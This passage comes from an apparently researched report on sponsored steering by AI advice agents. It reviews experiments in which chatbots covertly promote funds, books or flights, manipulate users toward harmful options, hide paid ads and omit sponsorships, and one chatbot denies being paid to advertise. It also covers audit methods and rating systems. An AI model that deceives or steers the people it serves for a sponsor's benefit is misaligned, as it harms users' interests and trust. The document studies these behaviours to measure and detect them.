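For someone investing 50 units a period, this gives 43.68 with A and 42.68 with B, so A is better. For someone investing 100, it gives 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B, so B is better. The two are equal at about 66.7 units. Since both funds follow the same index, the better one for a given investment stays better whatever the market does.

In two versions of the experiment, the adviser was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, they told it to promote a randomly chosen fund, without telling the investors. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each adviser.

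| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, no owner named | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The first chatbot raised the share of right choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. At these rates, the chatbot helps investors as a group only if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time.

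Being good at the task gave limited protection. Among investors for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted fund A. Some of them may have just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, a familiar rule that gave the right answer here but that a chatbot could easily argue against. Investors for whom A was better had the most to gain from honest advice. Only 28.1% of them chose correctly without advice, compared with 74% to 86% when a chatbot promoted A.

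In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. This made no detectable difference, whichever fund the chatbot promoted, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to make people more sceptical.

The notice disclosed that the bank had an interest, but that interest could just as well have been in the better fund. Nobody told investors that the promoted fund had been chosen at random. If they had known, they should have trusted their own judgement, which was right 63.7% of the time, over advice that was right about half the time. The experiment therefore shows that a vague disclosure doesn't reduce reliance on a chatbot, but leaves open whether a precise one would.

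### Human advisers with the same incentive

Human advisers in the experiment earned the same £2.50 for a successful recommendation, and their clients also knew about a bonus. Switching which fund the adviser promoted changed the share of right choices by 31 percentage points when the adviser was an ordinary participant, 44 points when the adviser said they worked as a financial adviser, and 55 points when the adviser was the bank's chatbot. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, and when advisers promoted the worse fund, the gap between professionals and chatbots could be due to chance.

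Investors most often sent just one message, to humans and chatbots alike, so longer exchanges don't explain the chatbot's greater success, although its replies were longer. The chatbot mentioned fees somewhat more often than the humans did, but differences in the type of argument didn't explain its advantage either. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each transcript was, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in success. A model may rate its own style of argument more highly, but ratings by one of Anthropic's models gave similar results.

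Investors were only slightly less satisfied with the first chatbot's advice when it promoted the worse fund, rating it 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one. An operator could detect that gap across thousands of ratings, but one investor could not detect it from a single impression.

### Harmful advice that people found helpful

Steering can also lead people to choices that are plainly bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants imaginary problems about either shopping or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. When choosing a fitness tracker, for example, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that went over budget for unnecessary features, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed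 them with an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had a hidden goal. Its instructions gave it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

In the shopping problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second agent and 28.3% with the neutral one, according to the paper's results section. (Its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The third agent's list of tactics did not raise these rates, which were 59.6% in the shopping problems and 41.5% in the emotional ones. As in the book experiment, a model with a goal could persuade people without being told how.

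Even so, 86.8% of people in the shopping group found the second agent helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about ulterior motives, but some participants raised the subject in written comments. In the shopping group, 13.2% did so for the second agent and 28.9% for the third, so the tactics seem to have made the agent more noticeable but no more effective. In the emotional group, fewer than 10% raised it for either agent.

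Nobody in the shopping group voiced this suspicion about the neutral agent. Unprompted suspicion may therefore be a better warning than a yes to a direct question, since about one in ten people said yes even when the book descriptions were neutral. However, each group had only about 40 people, and they all knew their choices wouldn't affect them.

### Advertisements inside the answer

An agent can also promote products while helping with tasks unrelated to shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked products into its answers as people planned meals, wrote stories or drafted cover letters. The 179 participants, who thought the study was about the chatbot's personality, used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads and a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

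Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Some mistook the links for sources, which made the answers look better researched. Among people using GPT-4o, the more capable of the study's two models, those who got unlabelled ads rated the chatbot more credible and helpful than those who got no ads.

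About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only a few clicked it. Many more questioned the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. Asking is natural in a conversation, but it relies on the chatbot to answer honestly about its sponsors. One participant complained that the chatbot had at first denied being paid to advertise.

People's opinions became more negative once the questionnaire mentioned advertising. Even some who had just rated the chatbot highly called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Asking directly about advertising will therefore elicit objections that people didn't have while using the product.

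The study is clearly limited by its small groups, with about 30 users for each combination of model and ad version. Its chatbot also inserted an ad whenever one was even slightly relevant, so real ads might be rarer and harder to spot. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a discussion of the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, Holtz (2026) notes that the sample may have been too small to detect some effects, and asks whether sponsored search results would have produced the same responses. (Holtz discloses part-time paid work at OpenAI.) The book experiment bears on that question for users' choices. It suggests that a chatbot that only lists sponsored products first is about as influential as a search page, while one that argues for them is much more so.

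### Recognising manipulation with a neutral answer alongside

People are far better at noticing manipulation when they can compare the manipulative answer with a neutral one. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of answers to the same request, where only one answer in each pair contained a manipulative pattern. The interviewer asked whether either answer felt manipulative or deceptive, without saying that one was meant to be.

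| Pattern | People who recognised it, out of 34 |
| --- | --- |
| Promoting brands | 31 |
| Posing as a licensed expert | 29 |
| Padding the answer to prolong the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Using training material of undisclosed origin | 15 |

Brand promotion was among the easiest patterns to spot in this study, but only 22.3% of the people using the persuasive book chatbot reported any bias. This study's design probably explains much of the gap. Participants saw a neutral answer, which real users never see, so they knew what the assistant would have said without the promotion. The interviewer's question also revealed what to look for.

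The example was also unusually obvious, because the user asked only which colour of light helps with sleep and the assistant added a list of lamps with prices. Someone who asks which lamp to buy expects a list of lamps, so the list wouldn't reveal any steering. An agent can therefore avoid the most obvious clue by steering only when the user already wants to buy something.

Participants mostly recognised answers that broke a rule or got in their way. They missed patterns that resembled normal chatbot behaviour, and some mistook flattery for politeness. This is worrying because flattery was the tactic most strongly linked with successful persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI were not clearly better or worse at spotting the patterns. All the participants were under 30 and used chatbots regularly, so the results may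 not apply to people with less experience.

### What people say about sponsored advice

Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports that 63% of American adults thought ads would make them trust AI results less, while 36% thought ads would simplify their shopping. Ipsos surveyed 1,085 adults online on 27 and 28 January 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, according to EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust for a Majority* (2026).

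Quad and The Harris Poll's *The New Rules of Retail Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) is based on a survey of 2,180 American adults in early February. According to Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*, 75% said they would trust AI agents less if "brand dollars" swayed the recommendations, and only 39% trusted agents to make everyday purchases for them. Quad sells marketing services and has an interest in how companies respond to these findings. The wording also makes the answer easy by telling people that money has changed the advice, so it is surprising that a quarter of them didn't say they would trust the agents less.

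Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the only survey here by academic researchers, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*. In April 2025 they asked just 48 people about ads in chatbot answers, and 64.6% called them unacceptable while 4.2% called them acceptable. One respondent feared hidden ads because, "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence". The experiments suggest that this fear is justified.

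These surveys measure how people expect to react to sponsorship they know about. The experiments show two reasons why people may behave differently. Most don't notice the steering, so their distrust of sponsored advice doesn't affect their choices. Those who do know may trust the agent less but still follow it. More than half of the readers who got labels and a warning chose a sponsored book, and investors followed the bank's chatbot as readily as the one with no named owner. A company that relied on surveys alone would overestimate how many customers it would lose by taking commissions.

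No study has yet asked people how sponsorship would affect them and then watched what those same people did. The readers who chose a sponsored book despite the label may mostly have been people who never minded advertising. A researcher could test this by asking participants the survey question a few weeks before the shopping task.

### One session with an unfamiliar agent

In these experiments, people met the agent once and had little or no chance to learn from the results of its advice. Someone who buys books through the same chatbot for a year might notice that it keeps recommending one publisher. The book experiment couldn't produce such a pattern because the sponsored titles were picked at random for a single session. Experience could also make people easier to steer, since Jones and colleagues found that a good track record helped an assistant mislead people later.

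The stakes were low too. About two thirds of the readers preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which book they chose. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse provider cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, based on the payoff formula and the index's expected growth. With so little to lose, following a confident chatbot could be a sensible way to save effort. People might check more carefully before investing their savings, though the Indian customers had a great deal at stake and still bought endowment policies.

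Salvi and colleagues also limited participants' opportunities to check, asking them not to look up the books elsewhere and prohibiting them from using other AI tools. Real shoppers can read reviews or ask a second agent, which might weaken steering. But they will only do so if they suspect something or are in the habit of checking.

Finally, participants in these experiments were using unfamiliar agents. People may put more trust in an assistant they have used for months, and it may know enough about them to argue more effectively. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) follows people using their own assistants and finds that, after an assistant recommends a brand, some users with no recorded interest in it search for it or visit its website within a week. But the study didn't randomise the recommendations, so it can't fully separate the assistant's influence from a need the user already had. Doing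 so would require randomly varying what people's own assistants recommend, and the operators are in the best position to run that experiment.

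## Tests of AI models and of agents in use

Researchers can also test agents without users, which lets them repeat the same purchase thousands of times. Some researchers give a model instructions that favour a sponsor and record what it recommends, which shows what an operator could get the model to do. Others examine products on the market to find out what operators actually do.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

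*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt named a few sponsoring airlines, picked at random for each trial, and encouraged the model to favour them but did not require it. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

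This was one of seven situations in which the company's interests conflict with the user's. The table shows the results for four of the models. A range means that the rate varied with the user's apparent wealth or with whether the model reasoned before answering.

| What the model did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
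| Suggested a sponsored flight to someone who had asked to book another | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | unclear |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| Didn't mention the sponsorship | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Left out the price | 0% | 0–9% | 0% | 0% |
| Solved a maths problem, but also promoted a sponsored study service | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
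| Suggested a sponsored payday lender to someone in financial trouble | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

(The third, fourth and fifth rows cover only replies that suggested the sponsored flight. The paper's text and table give different figures for how often Claude 4.5 Opus did so.)

In these tests, how often a model disclosed the sponsorship was a poor guide to how much it steered users. Of the four models, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsorship most often but also steered users the most. Claude 4.5 Opus steered them the least and almost never mentioned the sponsorship, so a user who trusted the more open of the two would have chosen the one that steered more. Checking facts wouldn't have helped either, because Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

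The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed richer. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of users whose occupation and circumstances suggested they were rich, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 62 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro also had a large gap, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for richer users by 17.5 points and had no clear effect for poorer ones. Richer users therefore can't rely on a poorer user's good experience with the same agent.

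Wu and colleagues also told the models to serve only the customer. This helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Operators therefore can't assume that telling an agent to be loyal to the customer will make it so.

All this behaviour came from a prompt the researchers wrote, so the results don't show that any travel company does the same. They may also understate what a determined company could achieve, since it could train a model to favour sponsors instead of just suggesting this in a prompt.

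### Asking for a comparison table

Users can give instructions too. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
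| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title attributes most of the improvement to the table, but the last request also told the model how to choose. Even without a table, telling it to pick the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate in the open-weight models to 2.4%. That instruction works for two similar flights at very different prices. Someone buying a washing machine may not know whether the cheapest one will last, and usually wants an adviser for that reason. The request to act as an independent adviser is closer to what that buyer would ask for, but it was the least effective,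 and two of the models followed the sponsor about as often with it as without it.

The experiment also put both flights in the user's message, so the model couldn't leave out a cheaper one that the user didn't know about. If a paid feed lists only five of six machines, a table built from it will omit the sixth, even if it compares the five neutrally.

Both studies use a second language model as the judge, instead of having humans classify each reply, and the results depend heavily on which model is used. On the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, the sponsored rate was 47% with GPT-4o as judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. Maier and colleagues at first measured a rate of only 4.7%, because their judge reached its word limit before giving a verdict. The effect of the comparison table is much more certain, since the rate fell to between 1% and 2% with all three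 judges. The judges' verdicts often differed on whether a reply concealed the sponsorship, so those results are far less certain.

Maier and colleagues measured the payday loan result without a judge, by searching the replies for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan". They found these in 95.8% of replies from the open-weight models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. This method would also count a reply that warned against payday loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and estimated this kind of error at below 2%, but even if all 30 were classified correctly, the error rate could be almost 10%. The true figure would still be very high at that error rate. People who urgently need money are also unlikely to ask for a comparison table before borrowing.

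Maier and colleagues also tested whether the size of the commission mattered. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. In the signalling models, an adviser steers when the commission is large enough to be worth the risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly responded to the size of the commission, so if anyone weighs the commission against the risk, it would have to be the company that writes the model's instructions.

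Newer models weren't clearly more loyal. The two highest sponsored rates in the reproduction, 81% and 73%, came from Qwen models released in February and April 2026. Neither study covers the leading models released since then. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, September 2026) tests how agents respond to products labelled as sponsored. According to the summary in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), agents are normally less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label, but this effect weakens when the agent is told in its system prompt that it works for a booking platform.

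### Running the same case twice

Wu and colleagues' experiment measured how often a model recommended the sponsored flight, but it had no baseline for measuring how much the sponsorship increased that rate. The missing baseline matters little for two similar flights at very different prices, since a model without a sponsor has little reason to recommend the more expensive one, but it matters a great deal for washing machines.

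A *paired-run audit* measures an incentive's effect directly. The auditor runs each case twice, changing only the incentive, and counts the cases in which the outcome changes. If the incentive has no effect, outcomes should change about equally often in each direction.

The retailer's agent in the opening example recommends the own-brand machine to 50% of shoppers instead of 30% because of the margin. Language models answer somewhat randomly, so this calculation treats the two runs in each pair as independent. In 100 pairs, the auditor should then see about 35 changes towards the own-brand machine (0.5 × 0.7) and 15 away from it (0.3 × 0.5). An imbalance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A hundred pairs would usually be enough to detect this amount of steering, without waiting to see how long the machines last.

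*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applies the method to travel agents that earn commissions. One language model is told that the company earns a commission and writes a sales message for a flight and hotel package. For comparison, a plain template states the facts about the same package. A second model plays the traveller, reads one of the two texts, and rates how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seems. A fixed formula then combines these ratings with the package's value and price to determine whether the traveller accepts. In the main setting, a message could change the package's perceived value by at most 5% of the traveller's budget.

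Over 143 pairs, the sales message led to a net 11 more acceptances (7.7 percentage points) when a Qwen model played the traveller, and a net 5 more (3.5 points) when a Llama model did. The Llama result could be due to chance, but a follow-up with 270 pairs found an increase of 3.0 points that was probably not due to chance.

Liu attributes these differences to the commission, but the study compared a sales pitch by a model that knew about the commission with a template that listed facts. A model with no commission might also have written a livelier text than the template and won some extra acceptances. A cleaner test would give the same model the same instructions with only the commission removed.

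The audit also used borderline cases, in which a message could most easily change the traveller's decision, so the increase over all travellers would be smaller. No real person booked anything, so the figures depend on how well a language model imitates a tourist, which Liu accepts is an open question.

Paired runs also require access to the agent's instructions. Someone outside the company can't remove a commission from them, so the audit needs the operator's cooperation or a regulator that can demand it. The auditor also has to remove the incentive everywhere it affects the agent. Deleting a sentence about commissions from the system prompt may not reveal the steering if the operator has also put the most profitable products at the top of the list the agent reads.

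### Agents that differ without a sponsor

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) shows why outsiders can be misled if they compare two companies' agents and suspect the one that recommends more expensive products. Kireyev asked 28 models to choose between hotel rooms in New York, based on 179 real hotels, and gave them no sponsor, no system prompt and no information about the guest. He presented each choice twice, reversing the order of the options the second time.

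Given identical tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose hotel rooms averaging $247 a night, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393. Someone who saw only the bookings might conclude that a hotel chain was sponsoring Phi-4 Mini.

Kireyev estimated how each model weighed price against quality, including how much more it would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review score:

willingness to pay = (weight on review score ÷ weight on the logarithm of price) × $250

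The $250 is a typical nightly price. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the result ranged from $68 to $1,071 a point. It was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, so a company could change what its agent buys by switching to a cheaper model from the same family. Published studies of human guests mostly imply much lower values, up to about $61 a point, although they measure somewhat different things.

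The models also favoured some brands over others. Five of the 28 almost always chose whichever option came first. Of the other 23, 11 were more likely to choose a hotel from each of the five major chains than a comparable independent hotel. That number fell to 7 after Kireyev adjusted for neighbourhood. Even after this adjustment, GPT-5.4's odds of choosing a Wyndham hotel were about 3.4 times its odds of choosing a comparable independent one. Models from the same company were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different companies.

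This weakens a method that looked promising earlier, checking which brand an agent's errors favour. Three mistaken recommendations of a Wyndham hotel would suggest that the agent had a sponsor, but GPT-5.4 might make them without one. Comparing the agent with another from the same company wouldn't be enough to tell. The comparison has to use the same model and, ideally, the same prompt, since small changes in wording also affected the results. For example, adding a mild description of the client raised one model's willingness to pay for a review point from $70 to $215.

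Five models, all small and open-weight, took the first option in 88% to 100% of cases. Whoever controls the order of the list could steer them without writing any instructions.

*PriceBench* covers only hotel rooms, and its models made each choice in one step without searching, so its dollar figures shouldn't be applied to other products, such as washing machines. It gives auditors a reason to measure an agent's ordinary preferences before they look for a sponsor's influence. It can't show whether a deployed agent's preference is unintended or was chosen for profit, because an operator could pick a model that favors expensive rooms.

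### Advertising in the tools that agents call

Researchers have to study systems in use to find out what operators do. Many agents reach product feeds and other outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each service runs an MCP server, which returns text that the agent's model reads before answering the user. The server's operator can include advertisements in that text.

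In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues tried to contact 332,130 MCP addresses, of which 101,363 were open and listed what they offered. They sent test queries to tools that appeared safe to call, and found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of the open ones. Of these, 226 returned ads when queried, and the rest showed advertising only in their descriptions or instructions. Among 122,656 software packages that people can install to run their own MCP server, 52 served ads.

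These figures are low, but they count servers rather than users, so a busy shopping service counts as much as a hobby project that nobody uses. Another 159,724 addresses required a login, so the researchers couldn't see what they returned. On the open servers, fewer than half of the tools that qualified for testing gave a usable result. The true share of servers with ads is therefore probably higher, and the share of agents' answers that contain ads is unknown.

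The ads gave the agent little information. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% had an explicit label such as "Sponsored" and 30.0% named the advertiser. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure, including these two, and 42.2% of the ads had none of them. In 64.9% of cases the destination wasn't visible from the link, most often because the link used a redirect on the operator's own site, so an agent would have to open it to find out which shop it was recommending.

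The agent's model may also leave the label out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't check whether labels reached the user. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models didn't mention the sponsorship in about 65% of the replies where they suggested the sponsored flight. If models dropped ad labels equally often, only about 3% of the ads would reach the user with a label (0.093 × 0.35). The real figure could be much higher, because Wu and colleagues' models had instructions to favour the sponsor, but it can't exceed 9.3% unless agents recognise unlabelled ads for themselves.

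Some servers adapted their ads closely to the request. When the researchers repeated a query, they got almost the same ads. Asking about the same topic with an intention to buy changed the ads about as much as changing the topic did. But a given tool was no more likely to label its ads when the user wanted to buy something, which is when a label would be most useful.

Many of these ads are evidence of a hidden incentive but not of steering. Most of the ads the researchers traced to a server's operator were affiliate links, which the operator may have added after picking the best products. Only nine servers clearly inserted sponsored items of their own, which can change what the agent sees or in what order. To find out whether commissions changed the selection, an auditor would need to see what the same server returns without them.

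Operators had placed the ads themselves on about half of the servers that returned ads, and the source was unknown for most of the others. Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 advertising networks for AI agents, but few servers appeared to use them. Rules that covered only these networks would miss many of the ads, so the researchers propose that MCP include a standard label for each ad.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

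In August 2026, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the only audit of ads in a deployed chatbot that Pouryousef and colleagues knew of. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa also discuss it in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). The four researchers created 91 accounts for imaginary users with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds, and held more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers.

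Accounts with lower incomes saw more ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad fell by 2%, so an income $50,000 higher went with odds about 64% lower (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The study found no clear relationship with ethnicity, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The study also can't explain the income gap. OpenAI or its advertisers may target poorer users, or the accounts' conversations may have differed in some relevant way.

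A much larger share of shopping questions attracts ads. SE Ranking, a search optimisation company, tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, according to *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026). SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports ads on 25.94% of commercial prompts. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% for Google's AI Mode. Search Engine Land reports that every ad SE Ranking observed in ChatGPT appeared below the answer.

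These audits support OpenAI's description of where its ads go. They provide much weaker evidence for its more important claim, in OpenAI (2026), that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased", because an ad can sit below an answer that already favours the advertiser. SE Ranking's data are slightly relevant here. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*, the answer cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of ad placements, compared with 11.53% in AI Mode. But we can't tell whether the ads affected the citations without knowing how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if there were no ads. Citation data also miss answers that recommend a company without citing its website.

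Such audits also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the rules for ChatGPT's ads changed four times between March and August. Other companies' ad formats need separate tests. Qiu and Mei note that Microsoft introduces Copilot's ads with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation, so the ad can read more like a continuation of the advice.

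Advertisers could run the missing test without OpenAI's help. A company could switch its campaign on and off on randomly chosen days, ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every day, and check whether ChatGPT recommends it more often while the ads are running. This external paired-run audit would detect any direct link between buying ads and appearing in answers. It wouldn't detect a bias built into the model by training, because that bias would remain on days when the campaign was off.

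## Ratings and reputation, from online marketplaces to agent registries

Ratings pool the experience of people who could each learn little alone. At the rates assumed earlier, it takes 26 checked outcomes to recognise a loyal agent. Someone who makes one purchase a week and can check one in four needs about two years to collect that many. If 1,000 such users report what they see, they produce about 250 checked outcomes a week and reach 26 within a day. Ruling out slight steering requires about 275 outcomes, which would take them just over a week.

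Ratings also increase what an agent loses when a user catches it steering. In an earlier example, a user's trust was worth $96 to an agent, so it gained by losing that user for a $300 commission on a loan. If the user's complaint drives away three more people like them, the agent loses $384 and steering is no longer profitable. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) describes how passing reputations from person to person can deter cheating and discourage dishonest sellers from joining the market.

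### What a good name is worth on eBay

Much of the early evidence comes from the auction site eBay, where buyers usually pay before the seller ships the item. In eBay's early years, each side could rate the other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale. The auction page showed the seller's net score, which was the number of users who had given the seller a positive rating minus the number who had given a negative one.

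Sellers with high scores may get better prices for reasons other than their scores, since experienced sellers also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. Co-author John Swanson, a postcard dealer, had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names with no ratings. Both lots had the same starting price and came with the same service, but they went on sale two weeks apart.

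In the 198 usable pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. After accounting for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established name. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 1% less to 19% more, and is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a good reputation lowers prices.

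Resnick and colleagues then bought lots from three of the new sellers so that they could leave one or two complaints about each, saying that the goods were not as described or were in worse condition than listed. In another 35 pairs of lots, the complaints didn't affect what buyers were willing to pay. eBay's records for one day in 1999 suggest that they should have. New sellers with a clean record got a neutral or negative rating in 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.50% for those with one earlier blemish. Buyers may not have seen the complaints, because they had to click on the net score to find them.

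An 8.1% premium is worth about $1.20 on a $15 lot. A dealer who expects to sell 500 more lots could therefore lose up to $600 by ruining a good reputation. The loss is smaller if the dealer can register a new name and quickly build a reputation under it.

### Ways that ratings go wrong

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model what happens when people can change their names freely. Players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. When nobody can change names, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. When they can, a player can cheat, drop the name and return as a newcomer. If others cooperate with newcomers, that player earns 2 in every round instead of 1.

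Cooperation can survive if established players take advantage of newcomers, who must accept this before others will treat them well. Under this arrangement, a player who cheats gains an extra 1 today, but after changing names gets −1 instead of 1 from the next established player. Cheating is worthwhile only if the player is more likely than not to leave the game before that encounter.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers does. This distrust is therefore unavoidable when people can easily change names. Charging an entry fee would make newcomers easier to trust but would keep out people who have little to gain from joining. Alternatively, an issuer could give each person one permanent identifier per marketplace, without revealing who they are.

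By this reasoning, users should be wary of an agent with no track record, because it may be an old agent under a new name. But in Jones and colleagues' experiment, most of the participants' trust in the AI was there from the start.

Retaliation can also distort ratings. On early eBay, a buyer who complained about a seller risked getting a complaint in return. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay's founder urged users to give negative ratings when sellers deserved them, apparently because many held back because they feared retaliation. They also mention a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment.

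In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) found that this kind of reciprocity makes ratings less accurate, which hampers trust and trade. In their laboratory experiments, changing how feedback flows could improve accuracy, trust and trade. For example, a site can hide ratings until both parties have submitted them, so that neither can respond to the other's. Someone who rates a shopping agent has little reason to fear a bad rating in return, but retaliation could become a problem again where agents hire and rate one another.

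Many unhappy customers say nothing. In the eBay data that Resnick and colleagues cite, about half of buyers left a rating, and sellers received negative ratings only 1% of the time. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, measure positive ratings as a share of all sales, so silence lowers a seller's score. Suppose two sellers each make 1,000 sales. One gets 600 positive ratings and 4 negative ones, and the other gets 400 and 3. Both have 99.3% positive ratings, but the first received a positive rating on 60% of sales and the second on 40%.

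Ratings also tend to rise over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden attribute this to raters who don't want to harm the person they are rating. As the average rises, an honest but middling rating does more damage, so raters feel more pressure to give a high one.

Sellers can buy good reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The products' ratings rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, the ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

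### When steered users are satisfied

Even if every user rated honestly, the ratings wouldn't reveal steering that users hadn't noticed. In the book and fund experiments, people were about as content with steered choices as with others. An agent that steers users can even get higher satisfaction ratings as a result.

Suppose two agents advise people for whom a $600 washing machine is the best choice. The loyal agent recommends that machine, and 90% of its users are happy with it. The steering agent recommends a slightly better $900 machine on which it earns a commission, and 95% of its users are happy. If a disappointing machine is as bad for the buyer as losing $600, the lower risk of disappointment is worth $30 to each buyer, who pays $300 more for it.

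Each user rates only the machine they bought, so the steering agent gets the higher rating. More ratings would only make people more confident in the wrong ranking. If the loyal agent's operator then trained it to earn higher ratings, it could learn to recommend the $900 machine too, without anyone paying a commission.

Ratings still help against steering when users can see the bad result, as when an agent recommends a machine that soon breaks.

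### A public registry of agents

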